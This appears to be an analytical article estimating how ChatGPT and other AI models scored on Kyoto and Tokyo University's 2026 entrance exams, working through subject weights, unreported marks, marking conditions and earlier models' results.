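The third problem involved acetals, compounds in which two oxygen atoms attach to the same carbon atom. According to *2026年度 京大化学 第3問* (2026), most applicants were probably seeing the reaction for the first time and had to understand it on the spot before working out the structures. The same solution recommends spending no more than 20 minutes on the problem. Medical applicants have 180 minutes for two sciences, or 22 minutes per chemistry problem if they divide the time evenly.

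The third and fourth problems required structural formulas, which applicants draw by hand. The coverage omits how ChatGPT presented its formulas. It may have typed them as text or used standard chemical names, and the markers evidently accepted what it submitted.

### Physics and the other sciences

ChatGPT fell short of full marks in physics, but its exact score is unclear. The reported figure of over 90% for physics and chemistry probably refers to Tokyo, because ChatGPT scored 100% in Kyoto chemistry.

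Kyoto's policy in physics is to test knowledge, physical reasoning and calculation, and to include some written-answer questions that show the applicant's train of thought. In 2026 the first problem began with a small ball sliding down a ramp, then moved on to a charged object circling in a magnetic field and to colliding balls. In its notes, Kyoto University describes the opening part, where the ramp is fixed to the floor, as basic. Applicants had to find how long the ball takes to descend from height h and use the conversion of its potential energy into kinetic energy.

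The applicant is expected to start from the two forces on the ball, gravity and the push of the ramp. Together they give it a downward acceleration of g sin²θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the ramp's angle. The ball therefore takes √(2h/g) ÷ sin θ to descend a height h, and its speed at the bottom is √(2gh), whatever the angle. The problem then puts the ramp on a frictionless floor, so that it slides backwards as the ball comes down. These formulas no longer apply, and the applicant has to account for momentum as well as energy.

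A model that scores 100% in mathematics probably had little trouble with the algebra here, but it could have lost marks by misreading a figure or leaving out part of an explanation.

Biology is the other option for medicine. The policy puts more weight on interpreting observations and experiments and drawing conclusions from them, and applicants have to write out some of their interpretations and conclusions. The reports don't include a biology mark. Kyoto also offers earth science, but medical applicants can't choose it. The first earth science problem in 2026 was about measuring the masses of stars, and Kyoto University's key lists seven calculations and one term, "white dwarf". LifePrompt may have skipped this paper, since the reported total of 11 subjects can be reached without it.

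### English

English is worth more points than any other paper for law applicants, and as many as the two sciences combined for medical applicants. ChatGPT's English mark would therefore help explain its totals more than any other missing figure.

Kyoto's English exam relies heavily on translation between English and Japanese, in both directions. The policy lists the grammar that the examiners care about most: relative clauses, hypothetical statements, participle constructions and what each pronoun refers to. Applicants also have to guess the meaning of unfamiliar words from context and follow the argument of the whole text.

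ChatGPT lost marks on translation, although this is one of the things language models do best. One possible reason is that an exam translation has a different purpose from an ordinary one. A professional translator can recast a long sentence to make it read well, but a Kyoto applicant has to show that they understood its structure and could lose points for a smooth version that blurs what a pronoun refers to. Applicants learn to translate with the marker in mind, whereas ChatGPT would do so only if its prompt asked for it or it recognised the kind of exam.

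Translation into English presents fewer difficulties of this kind, since the main question is whether the English is correct and conveys the meaning.

### Japanese

The Japanese papers require more interpretation than any other Kyoto paper. The passages can be essays, stories or arguments, including some in the old-fashioned literary style of the Meiji period (1868–1912). Applicants explain in their own words what a phrase means, why a character acts as they do or how an argument develops. They also translate classical texts into modern Japanese.

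Law and medical applicants take different versions, though the scope is the same. The first passage in the 2026 science version was an essay about love and the words people use for it. Kyoto University's notes describe four questions on it:

- Summarise the difficulty that the writer had with the word "love".
- Explain what worries the writer about vocabulary that grew to keep up with foreign culture.
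- Explain how the writer thinks about expressing things in words, using similar phrases that recur through the essay.
- Explain what it means to think about love and write about it in a novel, which requires an understanding of the whole essay.

A good answer to the third question has to be short and connect remarks from several places in the essay, none of which contains the whole idea. ChatGPT could have understood the essay and still lost points for including too much, or for repeating the writer's phrases where the examiners wanted an explanation.

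Kyoto does not publish model answers to questions like these because it considers it inappropriate to give only one answer. ChatGPT's Japanese mark is therefore less precise than its chemistry mark.

Japanese was ChatGPT's weakest subject even on the Common Test, where it could choose from a list of interpretations. The Kyoto exam required it to write its own interpretations.

### History and geography

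The reports do not give ChatGPT's marks in Japanese history, world history or geography.

The Japanese history paper combines quick recall with short essays. Kyoto University's answer key for 2026 has 20 short answers in the first part, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. Most are names, dates or terms, ranging from an official in the third century to the privatisation of the national telephone company in the 1980s. A few are phrases, such as one about people moving from farming villages to cities and another about tenant farmers paying rent to a landlord for their land.

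The fourth part has two questions that require explanations, one on the structure of government when regents ruled on behalf of the emperor and the other on new developments in the economy of the Kamakura period (roughly 1185–1333). For each question, the key gives only the aim, which is to test whether applicants have an accurate grasp of the basics.

If each of the 70 short answers is worth one point, the two explanations are worth the remaining 30. A model with a good memory for facts could then get about 70% from the short answers alone. ChatGPT got only 25% in world history at Tokyo, where the markers criticised how it connected facts, but the same weakness would lose it far fewer marks on a paper like this one.

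One of the 70 is the faulty question about political meetings. The university published a notice about it on the day it announced the results, and the answer key still lists the answer the examiners had expected. ChatGPT may well have given that answer.

Kyoto's world history policy focuses more on regions and the links between them than on the histories of single countries, and some questions require applicants to explain a long-term development in one connected argument. In geography, applicants use maps, photographs and statistics to explain why something is where it is. The geography paper would have tested ChatGPT's ability to read images more than the history papers did, because the answer can depend on a contour line or the shape of a graph.

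### What the totals imply for the unreported papers

ChatGPT earned at least 486 second-stage points in law and 901 in medicine. Subtracting its perfect scores leaves the fewest points that it can have earned on the remaining papers. These are calculations from the official point weights, and LifePrompt did not report them:

- **Law:** 486 − 150 = 336 of 450 points, or 75%, in English, Japanese, and geography or history.
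- **Medicine:** 901 − 250 − 150 = 501 of 600 points, or 84%, in English, Japanese and the second science.

If ChatGPT got 97% of the Common Test points, the figures rise to about 345 (77%) in law and 509 (85%) in medicine.

In medicine, ChatGPT lost at most 99 points across the three papers combined, which still allows for a low mark on one of them. If it lost all 99 in Japanese, which is possible in theory, it scored only 34% there. Its English mark was at least 67% because that paper is worth more points.

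Kyoto sets a single English paper for all its faculties, so ChatGPT's score rate in English should be the same in both totals. For any assumed English rate, the totals then give the average on the other papers. The table uses the 97% estimate for the Common Test. Its last column also assumes that ChatGPT scored 95% in the second science, which seems reasonable given its results in mathematics and chemistry.

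| If its English score was | Law: average in Japanese and geography or history | Medicine: average in Japanese and second science | Medicine: Japanese alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 100% | Impossible |
| 80% | 74% | 90% | 85% |
| 90% | 66% | 80% | 65% |
| 95% | 62% | 75% | 55% |

The first row is practically ruled out because ChatGPT did not get full marks in Japanese or the second science. The other rows show that it cannot have done very well in both English and Japanese. If it had scored 90% in each, its second science mark would have been only about 69%, which is hard to believe given its perfect chemistry score.

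ChatGPT translates well, so 90% seems a reasonable guess for its English mark. In law, it would then have scored about 165 of the 250 points for Japanese and geography or history combined. If it got 80 of the 100 points in geography or history, it got about 85 of the 150 in Japanese, or 56%. If its English mark was lower, its Japanese mark would be higher. On almost any plausible combination of marks, ChatGPT lost most of its points on papers where it had to write prose for a human marker.

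ChatGPT beat every admitted applicant even with these rates. Markers rarely give full marks for essays and summaries, and the best human applicants lose points on them too. The top law applicant lost 150 points overall. ChatGPT scored all 150 points in mathematics, so it finished ahead despite a mediocre mark in Japanese.

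## How did the Kyoto results differ from those on the University of Tokyo exam?

ChatGPT did about equally well on the two universities' exams, but its lead over the top applicants varied. The lead was widest in the University of Tokyo's science tracks and narrowest in its humanities tracks, with Kyoto's medicine and law in between. Most of the difference in ChatGPT's percentage scores comes from how the universities weight their subjects. Tokyo's science exam also seems to have been unusually hard in 2026, which lowered applicants' scores.

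### Totals and leads

Applicants to Tokyo choose one of six tracks, Humanities I to III or Natural Sciences I to III, and join a department later. The three humanities tracks use the same papers and weights, as do the three science tracks, so ChatGPT has only two Tokyo totals. Kyodo News reported 452 points out of 550 in humanities and 503 in science. The highest passing scores were 434, in Humanities III, and 453, in Natural Sciences III. AcademicJobs' *Breaking Down UTokyo's 2026 General Selection Announcement* has some errors elsewhere, but its Natural Sciences III figure of 453.60 agrees with Kyodo's.

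The University of Tokyo (2025) scales the Common Test score from 1,000 marks to 110 points and adds it to the second-stage score, which is out of 440. The last row of the table is based on an assumed ChatGPT score of 97% on the Common Test.

| | Tokyo science | Kyoto medicine | Kyoto law | Tokyo humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's total | 503 of 550 | 1,176 of 1,275 | 771 of 885 | 452 of 550 |
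| ChatGPT's score rate | 91.5% | 92.2% | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| Top applicant's score rate | 82.5% | 86.1% | 83.0% | 78.9% |
| Lead in points | 49 | 78 | 36 | 18 |
| Lead as share of maximum | 9.0% | 6.1% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| ChatGPT's second stage, estimate | 90% | 91% | 82% | 78% |

The Tokyo humanities result is the least certain of the four. Overmarking by Kawai Juku's teachers of 5% of the available points in English, Japanese and the geography and history papers would account for the whole lead.

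ChatGPT would clearly have reached the pass mark on the University of Tokyo exam. Its totals were more than 120 points above the lowest passing scores listed by AcademicJobs, which were 316 to 330 in the humanities tracks and 346 in Natural Sciences III.

### A hard year for science applicants

The lead in science was 49 points partly because the top human score was lower than in the previous two years. According to the University of Tokyo, the highest score in Natural Sciences III was 473.06 in 2025 and 464.19 in 2024. A score of 503 would have beaten those by 30 and 39 points.

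The lowest passing scores also fell between 2025 and 2026, by about 23 points in Natural Sciences III and 18 in Natural Sciences I. They fell less in the three humanities tracks, by 2 to 11 points, and the best total in those tracks fell by less than 5.

Mathematics is the most likely cause of the difference. Japan Forward reported that many people considered the year's problems difficult, and the prep school chain Toshin said the science paper had become harder. Asia News Network reported that ChatGPT scored 120 out of 120 on it. A harder mathematics paper widens the gap between the top applicant and a model that still gets everything right, because it lowers only the applicant's total.

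### The subjects at Tokyo

ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses on the Tokyo exam look much like those on the Kyoto exam, with perfect scores in mathematics, over 90% in physics and chemistry, and weaker results in Japanese and history. The markers called its reasoning on the science version of the mathematics paper extremely sophisticated.

ChatGPT also scored about 90% in English on the University of Tokyo exam. That supports a guess of about 90% on Kyoto's English paper, although Tokyo's paper is quite different and includes a listening test.

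The reports do not give a mark for Japanese, but it can be estimated from ChatGPT's second-stage total on the science version of the Tokyo exam, which was about 396. Mathematics and English are worth 120 points each, the two sciences are worth 120 together, and Japanese is worth 80. Subtracting ChatGPT's 120 in mathematics and 108 in English leaves about 168 points for the sciences and Japanese. If it scored between 90% and 100% in the sciences, it scored between about 60% and 75% in Japanese.

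### Different weights, similar performance

Tokyo gives much more weight than Kyoto to the subjects in which ChatGPT scored lowest. The table shows each part of the exam as a share of the total score.

| | Tokyo humanities | Kyoto law | Tokyo science | Kyoto medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Test | 20% | 32% | 20% | 22% |
| Mathematics | 15% | 17% | 22% | 20% |
| Foreign language | 22% | 23% | 22% | 24% |
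| Japanese | 22% | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| Geography or history | 22% (two papers) | 11% (one paper) | – | – |
| Science (two subjects) | – | – | 22% | 24% |

The universities' own papers in Japanese, geography and history make up 44% of the total score in Tokyo's humanities tracks, against 28% in Kyoto law. Kyoto law gives more weight to the Common Test, where ChatGPT did well in every subject.

To see how much the weights matter, we can take ChatGPT's score rates from Tokyo's humanities exam and apply Kyoto law's weights to them. Its second-stage score in humanities was about 345 out of 440. Without the 80 points for mathematics and about 108 for English, it had 157 of the 240 points for Japanese and two geography or history papers, or 66%. With the same rates in Kyoto law, it would have scored:

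- **Common Test:** 97% of 285, or 276 points
- **Mathematics:** 100% of 150, or 150 points
- **English:** 90% of 200, or 180 points
- **Japanese and geography or history:** 66% of 250, or 164 points

That adds up to 770, and LifePrompt reported 771.

The same calculation for medicine, using the Tokyo science results and assuming 95% in the sciences, gives about 1,174. The reported total was 1,176.

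Such close matches are partly luck, since the English mark is approximate and better results in one subject could offset worse ones in another. But changing the English mark to 85% or 95% moves the law prediction only to 767 or 774, so the weights alone can still explain why ChatGPT's score rate was five percentage points higher in Kyoto law than in Tokyo humanities.

### The world history mark

ChatGPT's worst reported result on either exam was 25%, in world history on the University of Tokyo exam. The Asia Business Daily reported an assessment that ChatGPT had "knowledge but weak logical connections".

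Tokyo's world history paper traditionally begins with a long essay, often around 600 characters, in which applicants must use a list of given terms. The essay usually covers a development across several regions or centuries, so applicants have to show how events affected one another. The rest of the paper consists of shorter essays and about ten questions that need only a word or phrase.

Suppose an essay was about silver in the sixteenth century. An applicant could write that Spain mined silver at Potosí, that Spanish ships sailed to Manila and that Ming China collected taxes in silver. These statements are true, but they don't explain anything. A better answer would say that American silver reached China through Manila and helped the Ming government replace taxes in goods and labour with payments in silver. Both answers contain the same facts, but a marker who gives points for linking them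 would score the second much higher.

ChatGPT could have lost just as many points for length, since some of its answers were too long. Tokyo usually sets limits in lines rather than characters, and a line on the answer sheet holds 30 characters. The question pages alone may give a model a limit of 20 lines without showing that this means 600 characters. If markers ignore everything after the limit, an overlong essay with its main argument at the end loses the points for that argument.

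It is unclear whether the 25% covers the whole paper. The Asia Business Daily gives it as the score for the subject, but Kyodo News says ChatGPT scored 25% on "essay-style questions in subjects like World History".

Kyodo's version fits the other evidence better. The paper is worth 60 points, so 25% would be 15. Tokyo does not publish the points for each question, but if the short answers are worth two points each, a model with good factual knowledge could get 20 points from them alone. A total of 15 would then mean that ChatGPT also missed some of the short answers, which would be odd because the markers credited it with knowledge.

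The format of Kyoto's world history paper suits ChatGPT better than that of the University of Tokyo's. Kyoto has long given 60 of the 100 points to short answers and 40 to two essays of about 300 characters each. In 2026 the passages in the second question had 29 underlined points, and applicants answered a question on each. Some questions required applicants to interpret a source or reason from the passage, but most of the marks in such a section depend on knowing names and events.

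A model that got every short answer right and earned a quarter of the essay points would score 70% on a paper like Kyoto's but 50% on Tokyo's, where the short answers are worth 20 points.

### How much a 25% mark would cost

If 25% was the mark for the whole history paper, ChatGPT lost 45 points at Tokyo, or 8.2% of the maximum total. The same mark in Kyoto law would lose a similar share, 75 points or 8.5%. But Tokyo humanities applicants take two papers from world history, Japanese history and geography, and a model that scored 25% on both would lose 90 points, or 16%. Tokyo's science tracks and Kyoto medicine have no second-stage history paper, so the mark would not affect their totals.

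ChatGPT almost certainly scored above 25% on the geography or history paper that LifePrompt counted for Kyoto law. Its second-stage score for law was about 495, including 150 in mathematics. With only 25 points from the geography or history paper, it would have needed 320 of the 350 points in English and Japanese. Even with 90% in English, it would have needed 93% in Japanese, its weakest subject on the Common Test.

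However, ChatGPT could have lost first place in law with a mark of 25%. If it scored about 66% on the paper that counted, replacing that mark with 25% would lower its law total to about 730, just below the top applicant's 734.91.

The Tokyo result also depends on which papers are counted. It is unclear from the reports whether world history was one of the two that LifePrompt counted. If it was, ChatGPT beat the best humanities applicant despite scoring 25% on that paper. If it was not, substituting it for a paper on which ChatGPT scored 66% would have lowered the total from 452 to about 427, below the top applicant's 434.

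### Gemini and Claude

The reports support the claim that ChatGPT beat every admitted applicant at both universities, but not the same claim about the other two models LifePrompt tested. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) makes the claim about all three, but later says only that Claude exceeded the passing thresholds.

| | Tokyo | Kyoto |
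|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Beat the top applicant in every track | Beat the top applicant in every faculty |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 496 in science; ahead of ChatGPT in humanities | Full marks in at least one mathematics paper; totals not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Passed in every track | Passed in medicine; totals not reported |

In Natural Sciences III, 107 points separated the lowest and highest passing scores, so Claude could have passed comfortably and still finished well behind the best applicant. The Asia Business Daily names only OpenAI's and Google's models as beating the top score in that track, so Claude probably did not.

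Gemini almost certainly beat every admitted applicant at Tokyo. It scored 496 points in science, 42 more than the top applicant, and its humanities total was higher than ChatGPT's 452, which also exceeded the best human score. The coverage doesn't include Gemini's Kyoto totals, so whether it also beat every admitted applicant there is unknown.

Claude had some of the best individual marks, including the highest of the three in Japanese history and a perfect score in Tokyo physics. The Asia Business Daily attributes the physics score to the "Department of Physics", but this must mean the exam subject, because applicants to the University of Tokyo do not apply to departments.

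History kept ChatGPT from being the best model in every subject on the University of Tokyo exam. Gemini scored 80% in world history and 70% in Japanese history. If ChatGPT's 25% was for the whole world history paper, Gemini earned 33 more points on it than ChatGPT. According to Gizchina, LifePrompt's head, Satoshi Endo, thinks AI cannot yet process Japanese-language information well enough to write essays. Gemini's 80% is strong evidence against this as a general limit on AI, since Gemini wrote essays in Japanese for the same exam.

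Nikkei explained the results by saying that each model's strengths depend on its training data and characteristics. That may be right, but one exam is weak evidence for it. A model could lose many points on a single paper by misjudging the length limit, even if its knowledge of history and its arguments were as good as another model's.

### Toshin's same-day test

ChatGPT came last in the test that Toshin ran on the days of the Tokyo exam, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were both newer than the versions in LifePrompt's test. Toshin left out the Chinese model DeepSeek, which had done poorly in a preliminary test and whose latest version dated from December 2025.

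All three models scored at least 80% in both humanities and science. Claude came first in both, with a best score close to 90%, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5.2. All three got full marks on the humanities mathematics paper.

Toshin gave the models character limits, which addressed one likely cause of overlong answers. Its teaching staff wrote the model answers, point allocations and marking criteria on the day of the exam, so they had little time to check them. They gave partial credit. Toshin's parent company, Nagase, sells AI-based study materials, so, like LifePrompt, it has a commercial interest in AI exam results.

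The first of the models' two main problems was with figures. They struggled to take information from diagrams, and Claude could not complete a mathematics question that required drawing a region or curve on a plane. It worked out the necessary formulas but did not produce the drawing. If this cost Claude marks, the question must have been on the science paper, because Claude lost none on the humanities paper.

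ChatGPT scored 120 out of 120 in LifePrompt's test, so it either produced an acceptable drawing, perhaps by running code, or described the shape well enough for Kawai Juku's teachers to accept the description. An applicant with a pencil could easily draw the shape once the formulas were done, but a chatbot's marks for such a question can depend on what the markers let it submit.

The second problem was interpreting historical sources. Tokyo's Japanese history questions often provide documents and ask applicants to explain something about the period. A good answer puts the details in the documents into the general terms that historians use. For instance, if a document lists the rice, cloth and labour that villagers owed, the applicant needs to identify the tax system and explain how it worked. Toshin found that the models tended just to summarise the documents.

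This resembles the criticism of ChatGPT's world history answers. In both cases, the model had the relevant information but did not turn it into the explanation the markers wanted. Two groups of teachers independently noticed similar faults in AI history answers, so the low marks were probably not just a quirk of Kawai Juku's marking.

### How much depended on the markers and the input

GPT-5.2 is the only model that was used in both tests, so its scores are the best way to compare them. Toshin's results cover the second stage, and the LifePrompt figures below are estimates for the same papers.

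| | LifePrompt | Toshin |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Images | Typed text, with figures as images |
| Length limits based on the answer sheet | Not reported | Yes |
| Markers | Kawai Juku teachers | Toshin staff |
| GPT-5.2 in humanities | About 78% | At least 80% |
| GPT-5.2 in science | About 90% | At least 80%, but below Claude |
| GPT-5.2 against Gemini in humanities | Behind | Behind |
| GPT-5.2 against Gemini in science | Ahead by 7 points | Behind |

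GPT-5.2 apparently scored slightly higher in humanities in Toshin's test and in science in LifePrompt's. More generous grading by Kawai Juku's teachers would not alone explain this, since it should have raised both LifePrompt scores. A more likely explanation for the humanities result is that Toshin's character limits kept GPT-5.2 from losing points for length.

Reading the questions from images does not seem to have hurt ChatGPT much. Its science score was no better with typed text, which should have helped because a misread symbol can ruin a calculation. The comparison is rough, because the two tests had different markers and perhaps different settings, and a model's answers vary from run to run.

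The ranking of the models is less reliable than their overall level. Gemini and ChatGPT were seven points apart in LifePrompt's science test, or 1.3% of the total, and they swapped places in Toshin's. Google had released a newer Gemini by then, but with such a small gap, luck or a difference in marking could also have changed the order.

Toshin compared the models only with the usual pass mark, which it put at about 60% of the total score, but its results also support LifePrompt's claim about first place. A score of 80% on the second stage is 352 points, and ChatGPT's Common Test result adds about 107, for a total of 459. This is higher than the best admitted applicant's total in either science or humanities. The newer Gemini and Claude would also have beaten both of those applicants if they scored about 93% or more on the Common Test. The claim that all three models outscored every applicant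 at Tokyo may therefore be true of the versions Toshin tested, although the reports on LifePrompt's test do not support it for Claude.

Toshin tested only the Tokyo exam, so only one set of markers has graded ChatGPT's written answers to the Kyoto exam. Toshin's humanities result is somewhat reassuring about the Kyoto law result, since different teachers gave ChatGPT at least as high a score on similar subjects. In science, ChatGPT's score in Toshin's test could have been as much as ten percentage points lower than in LifePrompt's. A drop of that size on Kyoto's medical papers would be 100 points, more than ChatGPT's lead of 78. Remarking seems unlikely to lower the score that much, because 400 of the 1,000 second-stage points come from mathematics and chemistry, where markers are least likely to disagree.

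## How did earlier models do, and where does GPT-5.2 stand now?

ChatGPT failed the University of Tokyo's exam in 2024, passed it in 2025 and outscored every admitted applicant in 2026. LifePrompt ran all three tests, using a newer OpenAI model each time. It apparently did not test ChatGPT on Kyoto's exam before 2026, so the evidence of improvement comes only from Tokyo's exam and the Common Test.

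In the table, the exam results come from Kyodo News, the Common Test scores from the Malaysian news agency Bernama, and the mathematics marks from Asia News Network.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | o1 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Common Test, humanities subjects | 66% | 91% | 97% |
| University of Tokyo exam | Failed every track | Passed | Beat the top applicant |
| Tokyo science mathematics | Not reported | 38 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
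| Kyoto University exam | Not tested | Not tested | Beat the top applicant |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, starts writing its answer straight away. o1, released in 2024, was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering, as GPT-5.2 Thinking does.

### The Common Test

The Common Test scores cover the subjects that applicants to Humanities I, Tokyo's law track, usually take.

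An easier test explains little of ChatGPT's jump from 66% to 91%. The University of Tokyo's *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025), a table of applicants' marks, gives the average Common Test scores of those who passed the first screening. In Humanities III, which uses the same subjects as Humanities I, the average rose from 83% in 2024 to 86% in 2025. ChatGPT's score went from 17 percentage points below that average to five above it.

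A human with ChatGPT's 2024 score could not have sat the second-stage exam for Humanities III, because the lowest score that qualified was 69%. The university did not screen applicants to Humanities I or II that year, so the second stage would have decided the result there.

### What the totals could have been

The 2026 coverage doesn't give ChatGPT's totals for the two earlier years, but the university's pass marks limit what they could have been. These are the lowest passing scores, out of 550:

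| Track | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities I | 331.02 | 336.29 |
| Humanities II | 332.23 | 332.24 |
| Humanities III | 331.09 | 321.93 |
| Natural Sciences I | 326.24 | 321.00 |
| Natural Sciences II | 314.14 | 313.15 |
| Natural Sciences III | 380.48 | 368.67 |

GPT-4 failed every track in 2024, so it must have scored below 331.02 in humanities and 314.14 in science. Two years later, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 452 in humanities and 503 in science, gains of more than 120 and more than 188 points.

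The Common Test accounts for about 34 points of the humanities gain. It is worth 110 points at Tokyo, so ChatGPT's score of 66% in 2024 was worth about 73 points and its 97% in 2026 was worth about 107. Most of the improvement therefore came on the university's own papers, where ChatGPT's humanities score rose from less than 59% in 2024 to about 78% in 2026.

The Common Test may have mattered more to the first pass, in 2025. o1 scored 91% on it, which gave it about 100 points before the second stage, so it needed only 54% on Tokyo's papers to get into Humanities I. If GPT-4 had narrowly failed, o1 could have passed without writing better second-stage answers.

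Kyodo News does not specify which tracks o1 passed. Academic Jobs' *AI Breakthrough*, an article on a careers site, says o1 reached the pass mark for Natural Sciences III, the hardest track. If so, o1 scored at least 369 in science, enough to pass the other two science tracks too. But the site is not a strong source, since it gives the 2025 pass mark for that track as about 385, more than 16 points above the university's figure.

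With 38 in mathematics, o1 can't have come first in Natural Sciences III. Full marks in everything else, including the Common Test, would have brought its total to 468, and the top applicant that year had 473.06.

### Did o1 really pass?

One report contradicts the claim that ChatGPT passed in 2025. Asia News Network quotes a LifePrompt official as saying that last year ChatGPT "did not even reach within the range of passing the exams".

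The official probably meant 2024. He or she went on to say that it took "only two years" to reach the top score, which fits a failure in 2024 but not one in 2025. "Last year" could be a slip by the official or a mistake in translation.

Other evidence points to a pass. Kyodo News names o1 as the first model to clear the threshold. In October 2025, LifePrompt's head, 遠藤, described AI as a mind of University of Tokyo standard, which would have been a strange claim if ChatGPT had failed the company's most recent test seven months earlier.

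A pass is possible with o1's mathematics mark of 38. Suppose that o1 also scored about 91% on the Common Test in the science subjects, which would give it 100 points. It would then have needed about 175 of the 320 points on the other second-stage papers (55%) to pass Natural Sciences II, and about 231 (72%) to pass Natural Sciences III. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored about 86% on the equivalent papers in 2026, so even 72% seems possible for o1.

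### Mathematics: from 38 to 120

ChatGPT's largest reported gain in any subject was on Tokyo's science mathematics paper, where its score rose from 38 points in 2025 to the full 120 in 2026. The 2026 paper was widely considered difficult, so easier questions do not explain the gain.

The paper has six questions, so 38 points is roughly the value of two complete answers. According to The Asia Business Daily, the markers said mistakes in written explanations and a lack of detail had kept the 2025 model from getting even half the questions right. They found the 2026 answers much closer to model solutions.

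The markers' complaint is easier to understand with a simple example, which is not from either exam. Suppose a question asks for a proof that n² + n + 1 is never a square number when n is a positive integer. Here are three possible answers:

- **Checking examples.** The first four values are 3, 7, 13 and 21, and none is a square. This suggests that the claim is true but doesn't prove it, because a later value could still be a square.
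- **Half of the argument.** The number is larger than n², so it is not the square of n. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out the square of a larger number.
- **A full proof.** The number is larger than n² but smaller than (n + 1)², which equals n² + 2n + 1. No square number lies between the squares of two consecutive integers, so the number cannot be a square.

All three answers reach the right conclusion, but only the last would get full marks. A model that worked out the whole argument could still lose points by writing only the second answer.

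This may well have happened to o1. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1 solved about 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, an American competition that grades only final answers. Kawai Juku's teachers gave it 32% of the marks on the Tokyo paper. The two exams differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that o1 was much better at finding answers than at justifying them. ChatGPT also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so the teachers probably saw only the steps the model included in its final answer.

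Better prompts could explain some of the improvement. If LifePrompt asked for complete proofs in 2026 but only for answers in 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking would have had an advantage unrelated to its ability. The coverage doesn't give the prompts for either year. More generous marking is a less likely explanation, because some of the same teachers marked both years' answers and an 82-point difference is far too large for leniency to explain.

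Without this improvement, ChatGPT would have passed in 2026 but not come first. With 38 instead of 120 in science mathematics, its Tokyo science total would have been 421 instead of 503, which is above the pass mark for Natural Sciences III but 32 points below the top applicant's score. At Kyoto, if it had earned 32% of the 250 mathematics points in medicine, its total would have been about 1,005, above the average admitted applicant's 941 but well below the highest passing score of 1,098.25.

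### The Todai Robot Project

In 2011, long before ChatGPT, Japan's National Institute of Informatics launched the Todai Robot Project to build a system that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam by 2021. The mathematician Noriko Arai led the project, which was named after the university's nickname. Her team built separate programs for different subjects, and the mathematics program translated each question into formal logic before solving it. With this method, the system placed in about the top 1% on a written practice paper in 2016. But it could not understand longer texts in Japanese and English, and that year the team gave up on the University of Tokyo exam. Academic Jobs says that the robot "topped 80%", which probably means that it outscored about 80% of test-takers, not that it earned 80% of the marks.

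### GPT-5.2 in December 2026

OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models. It announced the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Nobody appears to have published results for a later OpenAI model on Kyoto's 2026 papers. The South Korean test that Jung reported in November 2026 used a newer model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It answered all 28 English reading questions correctly, as well as the mathematics questions, and finished both papers in an estimated five minutes or less. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, got 71 of the 74 questions right.

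These results are weak evidence of how the same models would do on Kyoto's exam. The Korean questions are multiple-choice or ask for a short numerical answer, so they don't test whether a model can write a proof or explain a passage well enough to satisfy a marker.

A newer model could add at most 114 points to GPT-5.2's Kyoto total in law and 99 in medicine. Most of those points are in papers that require prose, so a higher total would mainly mean the model was better at translation and at writing explanations in Japanese.

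The 2026 exam is also no longer a reliable test, because the questions and prep schools' solutions have been online for months and a model trained since February may have learned from them. Kyoto's next second-stage exam, in February 2027, will provide new questions.

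## Would ChatGPT have been admitted, and what does its score say about the exam?

A person with ChatGPT's marks would almost certainly have got into law at Kyoto, because the total would have been the highest of the year and law has no interview. For medicine, they would still have had to pass an interview. ChatGPT itself could not have applied, because Kyoto University accepts only people who have finished high school or have an equivalent education, and who sat that year's Common Test.

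### The medical interview

The interview carries no points but can rule out even the top scorer. Interviewers assess whether the applicant has the aptitude and character to be a doctor or medical researcher. The department then considers their judgement together with the exam results.

The interviewers see the applicant's school report, without the name, sex or address. They also have a statement, required of everyone who sits the medical papers, explaining how the applicant came to apply and why. The department says it wants people who look for problems and try to solve them, have strong ethics, can work with others and have an international outlook.

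ChatGPT has no school record and no personal reason for wanting to be a doctor. It could write a convincing statement and discuss medical ethics fluently, but anything it wrote about its own past would be made up. The coverage of LifePrompt's test mentions only the exam papers. The Asia Business Daily quotes Nikkei as saying that all three models were good enough for medical school, which can only refer to their marks.

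It is hard to tell how often the interview changes a result. In 2025, 288 people sat Kyoto University's medical exam and 109 passed, but the university's figures don't show how many of the others failed because of the interview.

### The same papers under different conditions

ChatGPT answered the same questions as the applicants, but in very different circumstances.

| | Applicants | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
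| Time for the Kyoto papers | 7.5 hours in law, 9 in medicine | Not reported, probably much less |
| Internet | Banned | Blocked for the Common Test and the Tokyo exam; not reported for Kyoto |
| Calculator | Banned | Not reported whether it could run code |
| Form of the answers | Handwritten | Computer output |
| Attempts | One a year | Not reported |

Kyoto has strict rules to make applicants rely on memory. It disqualifies anyone who uses a ruler or a pair of compasses. It also bans handkerchiefs printed with Chinese characters, English letters or maps, and supervisors can tell applicants to take off clothes with English writing.

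ChatGPT apparently worked from memory too, in a sense. LifePrompt blocked internet searches to make the Tokyo test fair, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago*, the transcript of a current affairs programme. The company probably did the same for Kyoto. But ChatGPT's training covered far more text than any applicant could read, let alone remember.

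ChatGPT's wide reading can't fully explain its totals. It should have helped most in history, where applicants have to remember thousands of names and dates, but ChatGPT's worst reported mark was in world history at Tokyo. It did best in mathematics, which requires much less memorisation.

A more serious difference is that ChatGPT doesn't run out of time or get tired. The models in Toshin's test worked through papers in minutes. People lose marks on questions they could have answered when they run out of time, and they make careless mistakes when they are tired.

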